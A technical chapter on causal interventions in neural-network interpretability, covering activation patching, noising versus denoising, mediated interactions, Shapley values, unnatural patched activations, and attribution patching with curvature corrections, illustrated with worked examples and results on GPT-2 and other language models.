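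## Causal decomposition: what replacing a component does

An intervention requires no approximation. We give a component another value, run the rest of the network and read the output. Causal inference has a notation for such changes, the *do-operator*. The expression $\mathrm{do}(M=b)$ means that component $M$ takes the value $b$ whatever the input, while every later part of the network computes its own value as usual. On input $x$ the intervention effect is

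$$e = Y(x) - Y\big(x;\ \mathrm{do}(M=b)\big)$$

where $Y$ is the output, for instance the logit difference. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a network as a structural causal model, which is a list of equations that each compute one variable from others. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. The only randomness lies in the choice of input and intervention. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient at the same time with and without a drug, so they compare groups. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt twice, and the effect for that prompt and that $b$ is exact up to rounding.

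*Activation patching* sets $b$ to $M(x')$, the component's value in a run on another input $x'$. The output on $x$ with only this value replaced is $Y(x, M(x'))$.

Published effects are usually averages over many prompts and replacement values, and Asiaee stresses that the choice of prompts and values is part of the claim. For example, a test that swaps internal units between two inputs checks an explanation under mild disturbance if it swaps each unit with probability 0.1, and under severe disturbance if the probability is 0.5. An explanation that scores well in the first case may score poorly in the second.

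### Choosing the replacement value

| Baseline | Replacement value | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | loss of everything the component writes, including what it writes on every prompt |
| Mean | the component's average over a set of prompts | loss of what sets this prompt apart from the average |
| Random prompt | its value on another prompt from the same set | the same loss, plus the effect of another prompt's information |
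| Matched prompt | its value on a copy of the prompt with one thing altered | loss of whatever depends on the alteration |

Early circuit studies used different replacement values. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists projects that used zeros, dataset means and values from other inputs, and cites the argument that both zeros and means take a model too far from activations it could have. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they generally recommend matched prompts.

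In one of their examples, the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that depend on which person is named. It misses any component that establishes that the answer should be a country, because that component's value is nearly the same on both prompts. Zero ablation could find such a component. Patching between matched prompts therefore answers a narrower question more precisely, and a patching effect of zero shows only that the component doesn't carry the information that differs between the prompts.

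The same holds for the IOI task. In an original prompt with the names "John and Mary … John", changing the last name to "Mary" traces where the model represents the identity and position of the indirect object. Changing it to "Alice" removes the repeated name, so it traces the heads that detect repetition.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* removes information about the input, while *spoofing* introduces false information, which can make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or give them a contradictory mixture of information that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing low, they replace the component with the single constant that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to the original ones. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage by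 this measure, because the expected damage from a randomly drawn value is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than the best one.

They compared the baselines on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. They measured damage as the average loss relative to the intact model's predictions.

| Baseline | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Damage by the best constant as a share of damage by this baseline (median) |
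|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing the component's output with the best constant. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. If they are right, a zero-ablation score on this task mostly measures disruption. The best constant can also mislead, because gradient descent fits it to the task. If all the prompts have the same correct next token, a constant that promotes that token could make an essential component appear unimportant.

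### Effects along one path

Replacing a head's output changes the final sum and the input of every later head and MLP. In the earlier linear example, with $a=1$, $m=2a$ and $y=a+m$, removing $a$ lowered the output by 3, of which 1 came directly and 2 through $m$. *Path patching* measures such parts separately by passing the replaced value to one chosen receiver and the original value to all others.

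Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In the first, an early component A affects the output only through a later component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and boosts or dampens the result. Patching either component changes the output in both structures. Path patching distinguishes them because A has a direct path to the output only in the second.

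In a nonlinear network, path effects do not generally add up to the total effect. Let $a=1$ and $m=2a$ again, but let the output be the product $am=2$. Setting $a$ to zero only on the direct path, with $m$ still at 2, lowers the output by 2, and so does setting it to zero only in the computation of $m$. These two effects sum to 4, but setting $a$ to zero everywhere lowers the output by only 2.

### Noising and denoising

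A pair of prompts allows two experiments. *Noising* runs the model on the original prompt $x$ and patches in a value from the altered prompt $x'$. *Denoising* runs the model on $x'$ and patches in a value from $x$. Heimersheim and Nanda associate noising with components necessary for a behaviour and denoising with components sufficient to restore it.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results, as logic gates show. We can write an AND gate as $x_1x_2$ and an OR gate as $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, with (1, 1) as the original input and (0, 0) as the altered one. For the AND gate, noising either input changes the output from 1 to 0, but denoising only one leaves the output at 0 because the other input is still 0. For the OR gate, noising one input leaves the output at 1, and denoising one restores the output from 0 to 1. A study that uses only noising will therefore miss redundant components, and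 one that uses only denoising will miss components that work only together.

Restoring a late component can bring back the whole behaviour without revealing where it originated. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's restored value already includes the effects of the earlier components.

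Researchers often express denoising as a fraction of the gap between the two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Y(x',M(x)) - Y(x')}{Y(x)-Y(x')}$$

The score needs careful interpretation when the altered prompt reverses the answer. If the logit difference is 3.56 on the original prompt and −3.56 on the altered one, a patch that merely erases all information about the names brings it to 0 and scores 50%. Asiaee's version also clips the score to between 0 and 1, which simplifies the statistics but hides components that work against the behaviour or overshoot it.

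### The interaction inside a patching effect

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the exact relation between the two experiments from mediation analysis, the part of causal inference that studies effects passing through intermediate variables. They call the noising effect the *natural indirect effect* (NIE) and the denoising effect the *pure indirect effect* (PIE):

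$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x) - Y(x,M(x')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(x',M(x)) - Y(x')$$

Terminology varies here as well. The computer scientist Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity they call PIE. The gap between the two is the *mediated interaction*:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x',M(x)) - Y(x,M(x')) + Y(x')$$

Adding PIE and INT cancels two of the terms and leaves NIE, so

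$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$$

Both experiments change the same component by the same amount, but they differ in the signals that travel around it. A transformer always has routes around a component, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it and the other heads in its layer add to the same sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the *bypass*. The bypass carries the original input in noising and the altered input in denoising. INT is the resulting difference in the component's effect.

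For GELU$(x_1+x_2)$ with original input (3, −1) and altered input (0, 0), take $x_1$ as the component and $x_2$ as its bypass. The four outputs are

$$Y(x)=1.954,\quad Y(x',M(x))=2.996,\quad Y(x,M(x'))=-0.159,\quad Y(x')=0$$

Noising lowers the output by 2.11, while denoising raises it by 3.00, so INT is −0.88. The table compares this with the two logic gates.

| Function and component | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
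|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$, either input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, either input | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $\mathrm{GELU}(x_1+x_2)$, $x_1$ | 2.11 | 3.00 | −0.88 |
| $\mathrm{GELU}(x_1+x_2)$, $x_2$ | −1.04 | −0.16 | −0.88 |

The sign of the interaction depends on the convention. For the GELU neuron, removing both inputs together lowers the output by 1.95, and the separate removal effects add up to 1.07. The joint effect minus the separate effects is therefore +0.88, the opposite of INT. The signs differ because adding $x_2$ reduces the effect of $x_1$ from 3.00 to 2.11, which makes INT negative, while the joint-minus-separate interaction measures the same change as an increase when $x_2$ is removed.

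Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that patching studies have wanted to measure the PIE but have measured the NIE, which also includes INT. Which effect counts as "pure" depends on the roles of the two prompts, so the PIE is not necessarily the component's real contribution. If we exchange those roles, the old NIE becomes the pure effect, with its sign reversed. The two experiments measure the component's effect in different surroundings, and neither isolates it from them.

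### Interaction as averaged curvature

Let $\Psi(z)$ be the output as a function of the residual stream $z$ to which the component writes. Going from the altered to the original input changes the component's output by $\delta_M$ and the bypass by $\delta_B$. The four runs are then the corners of a parallelogram, and we can label its points

$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B), \qquad 0\le s,t\le 1$$

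where $z'$ is the residual stream on the altered input. INT is $g(1,1)-g(0,1)-g(1,0)+g(0,0)$. Writing each difference as the integral of a derivative, first along $s$ and then along $t$, gives

$$\mathrm{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

Here $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram. The interaction is the component's change times this average curvature times the bypass's change. It is zero if either change is zero, or if the two changes have additive effects on the output. Its magnitude is at most the product of the lengths of the two changes and the greatest curvature in the parallelogram.

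In the GELU example, the changes are 3 and −1 and INT is −0.88, so the average curvature is 0.29. The curvature at the original input is −0.11, which would predict an interaction of +0.32, with the wrong sign. Measuring the curvature at one point therefore cannot replace the other runs when the changes are large.

### How much the two experiments disagree in trained models

The formula predicts that noising and denoising will agree when the two prompts are nearly alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by average NIE and by average PIE on several tasks and compared the rankings.

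| Task and alteration | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changes from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, on completing a span of years | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
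| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small concern the same model and the same task, so the drop from 0.919 to 0.509 comes from the altered prompt alone. A rank correlation over all heads counts the order of many nearly inactive heads as much as the order at the top, but the disagreement also affects the best-known heads. These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs with three unrelated names in the altered prompt:

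| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | induction, helps detect the repeated name | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.61 | 0.37 |

Restoring head 9.9 in the altered run raises the logit difference more than restoring any other head. Patching it in the original run (noising) lowers the logit difference only slightly, and the head ranks twelfth by this measure, partly because later heads respond to the change. For head 9.6, even the sign of the effect depends on the experiment. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 have the largest effects under noising, but restoring either alone barely raises the logit difference, because this part of the circuit depends on a repeated name and the altered prompt has none.

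The top 26 heads by NIE include all nine heads that help detect the repetition, but exclude the name mover 9.6 and one of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. The top 26 by PIE include all three name movers and those four backup heads, but only one of the nine heads that help detect the repetition. The PIE also varies a lot across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

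This disagreement is rare in the compiled Tracr models discussed earlier. Only 30 of the 129 models had any interaction, and in those the disagreement was zero for nearly half of the component-input pairs where patching had any effect.

### Patching several components at once

Researchers use single-component scores to select groups of components, and then patch the groups. Let $Y(S)$ be the output on the original prompt after patching every component in the set $S$, so that $Y(\varnothing)$ is the unpatched output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that for any set $C$

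$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(C) = \sum_{M\in C}\mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge 2}\mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

For a pair, xINT is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, which is +0.88 in the GELU example. For a larger set, it is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the separate effects and the xINT of every smaller subset. The equation holds for any function because each xINT is defined as this remainder. A list of single effects omits the entire second sum, which has about 67 million terms for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

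Patching the circuit's 26 attention heads with values from prompts with three unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Patching only the circuit caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched. These heads therefore help the model when the circuit works but push it toward the wrong name when it doesn't, and the interaction between the two groups is −2.52. The usual test of a circuit, which patches everything outside it and measures the loss, gives only the 1.44 figure and does not detect the reversal.

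MLPs interact as well. On the greater-than task, ablating GPT-2 small's second MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating its third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two layers partly do the same work, so ablating them one at a time understates their combined effect.

### Sharing interactions with Shapley values

If one wants effects that add up, the interactions have to go somewhere. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ of component $i$ includes an equal share of each interaction, as in the study-room example earlier:

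$$\phi_i = \mathrm{NIE}(i) + \sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ge2}\frac{\mathrm{xINT}(T)}{|T|}$$

With two components, the Shapley value of each is the average of its noising and denoising effects. In the GELU example, the values are 2.55 for $x_1$ and −0.60 for $x_2$, which sum to the output, 1.95.

The method is practical when there are few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) splits a head's effect among its queries, keys and values by running the head with all eight combinations of original and altered channels. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimates Shapley values for the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B, where an expert is one of eight alternative MLPs in a layer. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14%, about as much as removing a single expert with a high value.

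A Shapley value does not predict the result of any particular experiment. Both inputs have a Shapley value of ½ in the AND gate and in the OR gate. Yet when both inputs are on, removing one reduces the AND gate's output to zero and leaves the OR gate's output unchanged. Averaging over contexts hides this difference, which noising and denoising together reveal.

Extending the idea to pairs of components doesn't fully solve this. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) consider the parity of three random bits, which can't be predicted better than chance without knowing all three. They prove that some Shapley-type scores give every pair an interaction of zero and so miss the dependence. Others give every pair ¼ or −¼, although no pair has any effect without the third bit.

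Their alternative records a range instead of an average. For each component, they find its gain when it acts alone and its smallest and largest gains in any context. They measure redundancy as the gain alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy as the largest gain minus the gain alone. If we apply this to the outputs of the two gates, each input of the OR gate has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0, and each input of the AND gate has a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1.

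Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 combinations of ten heads on the IOI task. Head 9.6 made the prediction worse in its least favourable context, which fits its negative NIE above. But a minimum over 512 contexts can come from one very unusual combination, so these ranges describe what a head can do rather than what it normally does.

### When the replaced value is unnatural

A common objection to interventions is that they put the network into states it never reaches by itself, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Using values from real prompts doesn't prevent this, because the combination can still be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a class of activations that fills a disk of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate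 of (0, 1), both on the disk's edge, gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disk at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. They prove that the problem arises for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common methods produce activations in language models that differ measurably from natural ones.

The consequences can be serious even in a tiny network. Grant and colleagues construct one with three ReLU units whose sum is positive for class A and zero for class B. Two inputs of class A have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class-B vector makes the network classify it as A, as one would hope. But the only active unit is the third, with input

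$$0.5+0.5-1+0.5=0.5$$

and this unit is silent on all four natural inputs. The right answer came from a part of the network that plays no role in normal classification. The average of the two class-A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), doesn't activate any unit, so the network doesn't even recognise the mean of class A as a member of that class. This is a good reason for caution about mean baselines.

Grant and colleagues don't conclude that every unnatural activation is a problem. The direction in which a patched vector is unusual may have no effect on later layers, in which case the output is the same as for a natural vector. Whether a deviation is a problem also depends on what the experiment is used to claim. The experiment above correctly measures the patch's effect on the output, but it does not show how the network recognises class A.

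### Dormant pathways

The risk is greater when an algorithm searches for the intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a single direction in activation space along which patching produces the intended output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) argues that this direction may be the sum of two unrelated ones. Activations along the first differ between the prompts but have no effect on the output. Activations along the second, *dormant* direction could affect the output but hardly vary between prompts. Patching along the sum uses the variation in the first direction to activate the second, which changes the output.

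Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which is $x$. Suppose we patch from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along the direction $(1,1,0)$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output rises from 1 to $2\cdot2+1=5$, as it should in a successful patch. But the entire increase comes through the second unit, which is zero on every input without patching.

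Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the eighth MLP layer of GPT-2 small, where they looked for a direction that encodes the position of the names in IOI prompts. Patching along the direction that DAS found removed 46.7% of the logit difference. After they took out the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, patching removed only 13.5%. Patching the layer's entire activation didn't reduce the logit difference at all. In the residual stream, a DAS direction worked well and kept most of its effect in the same test.

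Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects correct answers. In the toy network, the third unit alone carries the signal. Patching along its direction, (0, 0, 1), gives the right output of 5, but removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output lowers the result to 1.8. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's prediction in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure, not a convincing illusion. Both points weaken the evidence from GPT-2, but they don't change the toy network result, in which a different patch produced the correct output through a unit that normally does nothing.

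Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the concern on a larger scale by planting dormant pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen disabled them to identify which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, DAS readily found the planted pathways. They dominated 81% to 100% of its successes, except where the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. Checking how far patched activations were from natural ones did not help, because by two common distance measures, the successes that relied on a planted pathway tended on this task to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

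They then examined the models without planted pathways. They restricted each later neuron to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. In every model and task, at most 0.8% of successful patches of ordinary kinds, including standard DAS, relied heavily on neurons outside their range. The exception was a version of DAS barred from using the direction standard DAS finds or the most prominent directions of the activations. When it had to avoid only one prominent direction, 49 of its 154 successful patches on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B relied on such neurons.

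These results are reassuring for ordinary patches, but the check can miss unnatural combinations of neuron values when each value is within its normal range. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which individual neurons left their normal range.

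## Predicting a finite effect from derivatives

Activation patching measures an effect exactly, but it needs a separate run of the network for every component. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for the neurons of a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A single backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to all of them, so researchers use derivatives to predict what patching would do. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how nonlinear the network's response is between the original value and the replacement.

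### Attribution patching

Let $a$ be a component's value on the original prompt, $b$ the replacement, and $d = a-b$. Write $Y(v)$ for the output when the component has the value $v$ and everything later runs as usual, so that the intervention effect is $Y(a)-Y(b)$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$Y(a)-Y(b) = \nabla Y(a)\cdot d \;-\; \tfrac12\, d^{\top}H d \;+\; R$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $Y$ at $a$, and $R$ collects the higher-order terms. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the others. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed it as a fast way to find components worth patching properly. Two forward passes supply $a$ and $b$ for every component, and one backward pass supplies the gradients. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. By Nanda's estimate, attribution patching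 is about 30,000 times faster.

The dropped terms also have an exact form:

$$\text{effect}-\text{estimate} = -\int_0^1 (1-t)\; d^{\top}H(a-td)\,d\;\,dt$$

The error is thus an average of the curvature along the line from $a$ to $b$, weighted towards the original end. For small changes, halving $d$ cuts the error to about a quarter.

For the GELU neuron with inputs 3 and −1 and a baseline of zero, the estimate equals gradient times activation. This gives 3.26 for the first input, while the true effect is 2.11.

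Attribution patching approximates noising if one takes the gradient at the original prompt, and denoising if one takes it at the altered prompt, as Nanda does. Noising and denoising can give very different results, as they did for head 9.9 in the IOI circuit, so two attribution patching scores for the same head can disagree even if both are accurate.

Because the estimate is linear, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. The real effects need not add this way, because the joint effect of several heads includes their interactions, which first-order terms omit.

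On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching approximates activation patching well for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, but badly for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. Nanda was surprised that it failed for the residual stream even near the last layer, where little except the final normalization separates a patch from the logits. It fails there because the derivative of a normalization layer is zero for any change parallel to the layer's input. The approximation can therefore miss most of the effect of patching the whole stream. It misses little of the effect of patching a head's output, which is usually a small vector at nearly a right angle to the stream. Nanda suggested treating the normalization scale as a constant, and later work did so.

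### Components that attribution patching misses

A researcher who patches the components at the top of the list will discover which ones were overestimated, wasting one run on each, but may never patch an underestimated component. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on false negatives and identified two causes.

One is the saturation of softmax attention. In the earlier example of a head with an attention score of 8, the gradient predicts only about 0.5% of the drop in attention weight that setting the score to 0 causes. In Pythia-12B, many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. The remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on:

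$$\text{estimate} = \sum_j \big(A_j - A_j^{\text{patched}}\big)\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_j}$$

In the example, this multiplies the true drop of 0.4997 by the gradient with respect to the weight. Doing so for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $10-9.9=0.1$, a tenth of the true effect, so a modest error in one path makes the component look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. Two paths that cancel in the full gradient usually don't cancel in all of these passes. The average is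 useful for choosing what to patch, but it no longer estimates the effect itself, because it has no sign and combines passes that each leave out a different layer's gradient.

The method with both changes is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their AtP\* scores and then patch them in that order. Among the fast approximations they compared, AtP\* did best and plain attribution patching came second. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

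### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute the quadratic term of the expansion, which attribution patching drops. The matrix $H$ is too large to build for every component, but the quadratic term requires only the vector $Hd$. To get it, they compute the gradient $\nabla Y$, keep the computation that produced it, and differentiate the number $\nabla Y\cdot d$. The dot product of $Hd$ with $d$ then gives the quadratic term. The procedure takes about three times as long as attribution patching.

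The same quantity gives a warning sign, which they call the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|d^{\top}Hd|}{2\,|\nabla Y(a)\cdot d|}$$

The score is the size of the first omitted term relative to the estimate. A score far below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means accounting for curvature could drastically change the estimate's size or reverse its sign.

The GELU neuron shows a limit of both the reliability score and the quadratic correction. The second derivative at the observed point is −0.108, which gives a reliability score of 0.15, but the first-order estimate is off by 35% of its own size. Subtracting the quadratic term raises the estimate from 3.26 to 3.74, further from the true effect of 2.11. GELU curves slightly downwards at an input of 2 but strongly upwards around 0, and the path from 2 to −1 crosses that region.

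We can solve this by splitting the change into $K$ equal steps and computing a new second-order estimate at each step. If $L$ bounds how quickly the second derivatives change, each step has an error of at most $L(\|d\|/K)^3/6$, so the total error is at most $L\|d\|^3/(6K^2)$. For the neuron, three steps give 2.20 and five give 2.14.

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads in several models. For the five heads with the largest true effects, they report the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

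| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

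The best result for a large model is on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, where five steps cut the error by 82%. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, and it also worsened the estimate for the GELU neuron, though by less. On factual recall, where the altered prompts contain a random token, the corrections hardly helped. This is odd, because both the multi-step method and the version of integrated gradients in the table converge to the true effect as the steps get smaller. On IOI in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35, so coarse steps are unlikely to be the cause of the remaining error. A mismatch between the computed path and the reference intervention seems more plausible.

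These figures describe the most important heads. Attribution patching was much more accurate for the typical head, with a median relative error between 4% and 7% in four models. The median error was 33% to 35% for the inputs of MLP neurons and 42% to 45% for the residual stream in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, which fits Nanda's earlier observations.

Even so, an error on one head can change which heads are included in a circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, head 4.11, a member of the known circuit, has the seventh-largest effect, but attribution patching underestimates it by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, and the correction moves it up to 12th. The score is less precise as a general warning. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged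 estimates had errors that large.

Running the correction separately for each head becomes expensive in a large model. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut: put the changes of all components into one vector, compute a single product, and extract each component's share. But component $i$'s share is then

$$d_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\,d_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other component that changes. Correcting the estimate for a patch of component $i$ alone requires only the term with $j=i$, so the shortcut gives the right correction only when the interactions are negligible or cancel.

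### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that attribution patching's error arises mainly in the layers after the patched component, not in the component's own nonlinearity. For an MLP neuron with input $z$ and activation $h=g(z)$, they compared the second derivative of the network's output with $g''(z)$. Across three models, the network's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting attribution patching with $g''(z)$ produced errors above 750%, far larger than without the correction.

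The chain rule makes this evidence weaker than it looks. If $\Psi(h)$ is the output as a function of the activation, then

$$\frac{d^2Y}{dz^2} = \Psi'(h)\,g''(z) + \Psi''(h)\,g'(z)^2$$

The neuron's own curvature enters the first term multiplied by $\Psi'(h)$, the sensitivity of the output to that neuron, which varies widely between neurons. Leaving out this factor would spoil the correlation even if later layers were linear. Zhang and Wang's own measurements suggest that the activation function matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M the median error was 35% for patches of a neuron's input and 4% for patches of its activation, and only the neuron's GELU lies between the two.

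The argument is sound for attention heads. A head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so any error in estimating the effect of patching that output must come from later layers.

### Integrated gradients

Another method is to average the slope over the whole path instead of correcting the slope at one end. For a single component, this gives the intervention effect exactly, as in the earlier formula for removal effects.

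In this form the method needs several backward passes for each component. Zhang and Wang estimate that one task on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, would take about 25 GPU-days, so the table has no entry for the method. Patching a head directly takes one forward pass, so the integral has little practical use for measuring a single head's effect. It serves mainly as a reference for approximations that need less compute.

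The usual form of integrated gradients moves all the components together and gives component $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = d_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_i}(b+td)\,dt$$

By the chain rule, the sum of the integrands is the rate at which the output changes along the path. The scores therefore add up exactly to $Y(a)-Y(b)$, the effect of replacing everything at once. They no longer have to equal the separate effects, and they depend on the path. For the GELU neuron, these are the scores for three paths from (0, 0) to (3, −1):

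| Path | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.93 | −0.98 | 1.95 |
| First $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 3.00 | −1.04 | 1.95 |
| First $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 2.11 | −0.16 | 1.95 |

Moving one input at a time gives the noising and denoising effects from the previous section. The first input to move gets its denoising effect, and the last gets its noising effect. Moving the inputs together along a straight line instead gives the forward terms with the gate frozen, because the average slope of GELU between 0 and 2 is $\mathrm{GELU}(2)/2$, which is the gate value.

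The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, −1) instead of (0, 0), the second input does not change, so its score is zero and the first input's score is the whole change of 2.11.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted integrated gradients to the edges of a circuit. An edge carries the output of one component $u$ to the input of a later component $v$, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) scores an edge by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. Their version, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts:

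$$\text{score}(u\to v) = (z_u-z_u')\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial z_v}\right|_{\,x'+\frac km(x-x')}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the original and altered prompts, and $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are $u$'s outputs on them. With $m=1$ this is plain EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$, which requires five times as many gradients, but the number of gradients does not grow with the number of edges.

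The blending avoids the zero gradients that saturation causes at the original prompt. It also allows a loss such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and original predictions. This divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero and plain EAP scores every edge zero.

However, EAP-IG only approximates a path integral. The embeddings move along a straight line, but the activations they produce do not, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Multiplying an average gradient by the total change in $z_u$ is therefore inexact, and the scores need not add up to the finite difference. Even an exact integral would not give the effect of patching a single edge, because all the other activations change at the same time.

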